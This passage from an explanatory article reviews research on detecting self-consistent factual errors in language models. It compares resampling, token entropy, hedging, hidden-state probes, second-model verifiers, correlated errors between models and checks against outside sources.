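The figure also depends heavily on the grouping method. Liu's main method compares the pairs of adjacent characters in two answers and groups the answers if at least 40% of the distinct pairs appear in both. It would group "The first survey was in 1987" with "The first survey was in 1991", because they share 25 of 29 pairs. A second method, which compares numerical representations of meaning, put all ten answers in one group for 79% of the questions.

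On a subset of 200 questions, the rate of single groups was 28.5% with the character method but only 6% to 9% with the entailment test that semantic entropy normally uses. The entailment test may separate answers that differ only in detail, and the other two methods may merge answers that contradict each other. Semantic entropy based on entailment still scored only about 0.51 on these questions, so sampling did badly even with the method that found the fewest single groups.

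Longer answers spread over more groups. When Liu raised the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200 on 50 questions, the single-group rate fell from 32% to 8%. Some of this drop occurs because longer texts have more room to differ in wording. A name or date takes only a few tokens, so the rate for short answers may be more relevant to fabricated details.

To look for a cause, Liu compared Qwen3-14B before and after the tuning that turns it into an assistant. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of the 200 questions before tuning and 28.5% after it, which fits the theory that preference tuning sharpens a prior. Another training recipe, used to tune Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu 3, had almost no such effect, with a rate of 0.5%.

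In a model based on Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after fine-tuning on example answers, then to 4.0% after preference tuning. Liu concludes that preference tuning is the main cause. However, the average number of groups fell by about as much in the first step (from 9.28 to 8.63) as in the second (to 8.01). Liu tested models with only 3 to 14 billion parameters, in compressed form, so the rates may not apply to leading commercial models.

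### Signals from the model itself

Token entropy needs only one answer. At each position t it is

H_t = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum covers every token v that could come next. Liu averages it over the whole answer. It can reveal doubts that are too small for resampling to show. If a model gives 1987 a probability of 97% and 1991 the other 3%, ten samples all agree about 74% of the time, but the entropy at that token is 0.13 nats. If the model gives the right year 99.9%, the entropy is below 0.01.

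In practice the signal is weak. Liu's overall results for Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA range from 0.49 to 0.60, partly because the experiments graded answers differently. Token entropy also did worse in larger models, scoring 0.62 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 0.54 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.49 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, though the Llama is from a different model family. Token entropy did better on arithmetic problems, scoring 0.72, but answer length alone scored 0.85 on them.

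Averaging uncertainty across tokens may hide part of the signal. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured the uncertainty of each token in responses where annotators had marked the unsupported passages. In Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, entropy separated the first token of an unsupported passage from supported tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

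A fabricated name could follow the same pattern, with more uncertainty at "Margaret" than at "Ellis", so a detector should look at the token where a name or number begins. But the first-token signal varied greatly between responses, and if one default value is much more likely than the others, there would be little uncertainty even at that token.

The wording of an answer helps readers even less. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters looked for hedges such as "I think" or "might". They found them in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and their scale of doubt had an AUROC of only 0.56.

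Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Even when the question omitted its subject and the model had to guess it, only 27.3% of wrong answers contained one. Hedges are still worth noticing, because hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. The team planned to measure consistency by repeating the questions but never did, so the results don't show how often self-consistent errors contain hedges.

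Asking the model whether its answer is true worked somewhat better in Tan and colleagues' tests, but not on TruthfulQA, where Liu's model accepted 89.7% of its own answers when only 41.9% were right. The method scored 0.43 there, worse than guessing. A consistent model may be particularly bad at detecting its own mistakes. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after allowing for benchmark performance.

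Asking related questions may expose some errors that repeating the same question does not. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes answers that have a self-consistency above 0.8 but do badly on a test of neighbouring facts. Low scores were more common for obscure facts. Another model rated the facts' popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 4 in the low-scoring group and about 7 in the high-scoring group. The test could therefore make a true but little-known detail look suspicious.

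Probes did best among the signals from a single model. Tan and colleagues' probe is a small neural network that reads the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer. It scored 0.75 to 0.86 under favourable conditions, since every error in its training data was self-consistent and the test questions came from the same dataset. When the team trained it on trivia and tested it on science, or the reverse, it scored between 0.69 and 0.79. Chauhan (2026) found in *DECK* that on questions nobody can answer, a probe on the last layer of Llama 3 8B did no better than chance, though a middle layer retained a weak signal.

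### Checking one model with another

A second model may have the fact that the first one lacks. Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to another model, the verifier, and trained a second probe on the verifier's hidden states. Their combined score is

score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model's probe + λ × score from the verifier's probe

They chose the λ that worked best on separate validation data. Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 1.5 to 8 points when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 5 to 10 points when they didn't. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 when the training questions also came from SciQ.

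Much of the benefit may come from using a more capable model. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised this to at most 0.845. Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, but that verifier's probe alone scored 0.874. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so Qwen2.5 7B's probe contributed nothing.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 raises many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of self-consistent errors also flags about 23% of right answers. If one answer in ten is a self-consistent error and the rest are right, fewer than three in ten flagged answers are errors.

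Users without access to hidden states can still ask another model to judge an answer. Chauhan sorts errors by whether they repeat and whether the model gives them a high probability. Token probabilities can still reveal a repeated error if the model gives it a low probability. If the model gives it a high probability, Chauhan argues, only an independently trained judge can detect it.

Independent training alone does not make a model a good judge of another model's answers. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o scored 0.84 as a judge of Llama 3 8B's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best judge of GPT-4o's answers but scored only 0.65, and it scored 0.63 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. These scores cover all errors, not just those that repeat on every sample.

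A second model is also of little use if it makes the same mistakes. But Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The low overlap also suggests that faulty answer keys explain few of the errors, because both models would usually give the same answer when the key was wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more agreement in multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

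The two findings are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose model A makes 100 self-consistent errors. On those questions, model B is right 65 times, gives varying answers 15 times and repeats a wrong answer 20 times, and 10 of those 20 wrong answers match A's. The overlap is then 10% of A's self-consistent errors, but 50% of the questions that both models consistently get wrong.

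When one model is used to check another, the 9.6% is closer to the practical risk, because it is the share of A's repeated errors that B would confirm every time. But it comes from a single pair of models, and the second was five times the size of the first. Multiple-choice tests probably overstate agreement on invented details, since they offer only a few ways to be wrong. When models invented software package names freely, most of the names appeared in only one model's output.

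Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate pairs of models agreed more often when both models were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Checking one model's answer against another's may therefore become a less independent test as models improve.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

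*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports correlated errors, with an average correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. However, a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so the correlation is weaker evidence about missing facts.

### Are repeated errors the popular defaults?

A strong default would make a model repeat a wrong answer, but so would a mistake in its training data. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions that people have written down many times, so the repeated errors in the tests by Liu and by Ganesh and colleagues may be mostly copied falsehoods rather than fabricated details. Tan and colleagues leave the causes of self-consistent errors open.

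Many defaults don't repeat on every sample either, as the answers about Chinese mining output showed. In the botanist example, city A has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 0.5, but 15 samples would all give city A only 0.2% of the time. A default can therefore be strong enough to cause a large drift without counting as a self-consistent error.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* comes closest to measuring repetition and typicality on the same answers. The researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models short factual questions, repeating each question ten times, and took each model's most common answer to each. They then measured how strongly that answer is associated in Wikipedia with the names and terms in the question, dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either.

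Models repeated their answers more often when the association was stronger. On the two smaller models, the researchers also tested detectors based on token probabilities, attention and hidden states. All did worse as the association got stronger, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

But this ratio doesn't measure general popularity. A city that appears in 100,000 articles will have a low association with almost any basketball player, because few of those articles mention the player. The results on repetition also don't clearly separate wrong answers from right ones. Right answers tend to repeat and to share many articles with the question's subject, which could produce the same trend.

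In another experiment, the researchers built a default into the training data. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the researchers picked it at random. They trained small models on half of these people, then tested whether detectors could tell the models' answers about those people from their answers about people who weren't in the training data. Some of the people left out differed from a person in the training data only in their middle name.

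When ρ was high, the models usually gave unknown people the value that went with their surname, and the detectors became much worse at telling the two groups apart. Models that had learned to reply "I don't know" about unknown people also gave that reply less often. This is good evidence that a default can make a guess harder to detect. But when ρ is 0.9, the surname gives the right value for at least nine out of ten people in the invented population, so the guess looks like knowledge partly because it is usually right.

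The same could happen in ordinary use. If a model answered "politician" whenever it had not learned a little-known person's occupation, every sample would give the same answer and resampling would miss the errors. But Chauhan predicted that errors about little-known subjects would mostly vary from sample to sample, and reports results that broadly fit this prediction.

Ni and colleagues directly compared the popularity of wrong and right answers, but they drew only one answer per question, so the claim that repeated errors are mostly popular defaults is an inference. Researchers could test this by drawing 15 more answers to each of the same birthplace questions. They could then check whether wrong cities are more likely to be more popular than the right city when the model repeats the same error than when its errors vary.

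### When only an outside source will do

Every signal described so far depends on some difference between how models handle a false detail and a true one. Sometimes there is no usable difference, because the first model gives the false detail on every sample with high probability and the second model either gives the same answer or also lacks the fact. The only adequate check is then to look the detail up in an outside source.

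The risk is greatest for subjects that no model has learned about. Chauhan tested three models on 500 questions that have no known answer, and the models often answered anyway. The best methods based on repeated samples, token probabilities or a second model's judgement scored between 0.48 and 0.59. A search can at least show that no source supports the answer, although the model should have declined to answer such questions.

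A model's confidence is also a poor guide to when to search. Liu gave a model 100 questions that require combining several facts. Supplying the relevant passages raised its score from 0.12 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but token entropy predicted which questions would benefit with an AUROC of only 0.485, no better than guessing. A system that searches only when the model seems unsure could therefore skip many of the answers that need checking. Basing the decision on the kind of detail and the harm a mistake would do makes more sense. Such a system would look up every case cited in a court filing, however certain the model seems.

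Automatic searches can introduce problems. When Ganesh and colleagues let models retrieve Wikipedia text, the models answered more questions correctly however the prompt was worded. But many errors that had persisted across prompts now varied, because different wordings retrieved different documents.

A source also helps only if the checker compares the answer with it correctly. Liu had a small language model compare answers with the benchmark's reference answers, and the model detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.58.

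The source must also be independent of the mistake. A search for the nonexistent paper "Education governance and datafication" finds papers that cite it, so the journal's contents page would be a better check. A search for an invented software package may find an attacker's upload. A second model that also dates the lichen survey to 1987 does not confirm the date, but the newsletter in which Ishbel Gillies printed her list would show that the survey took place in 1974.
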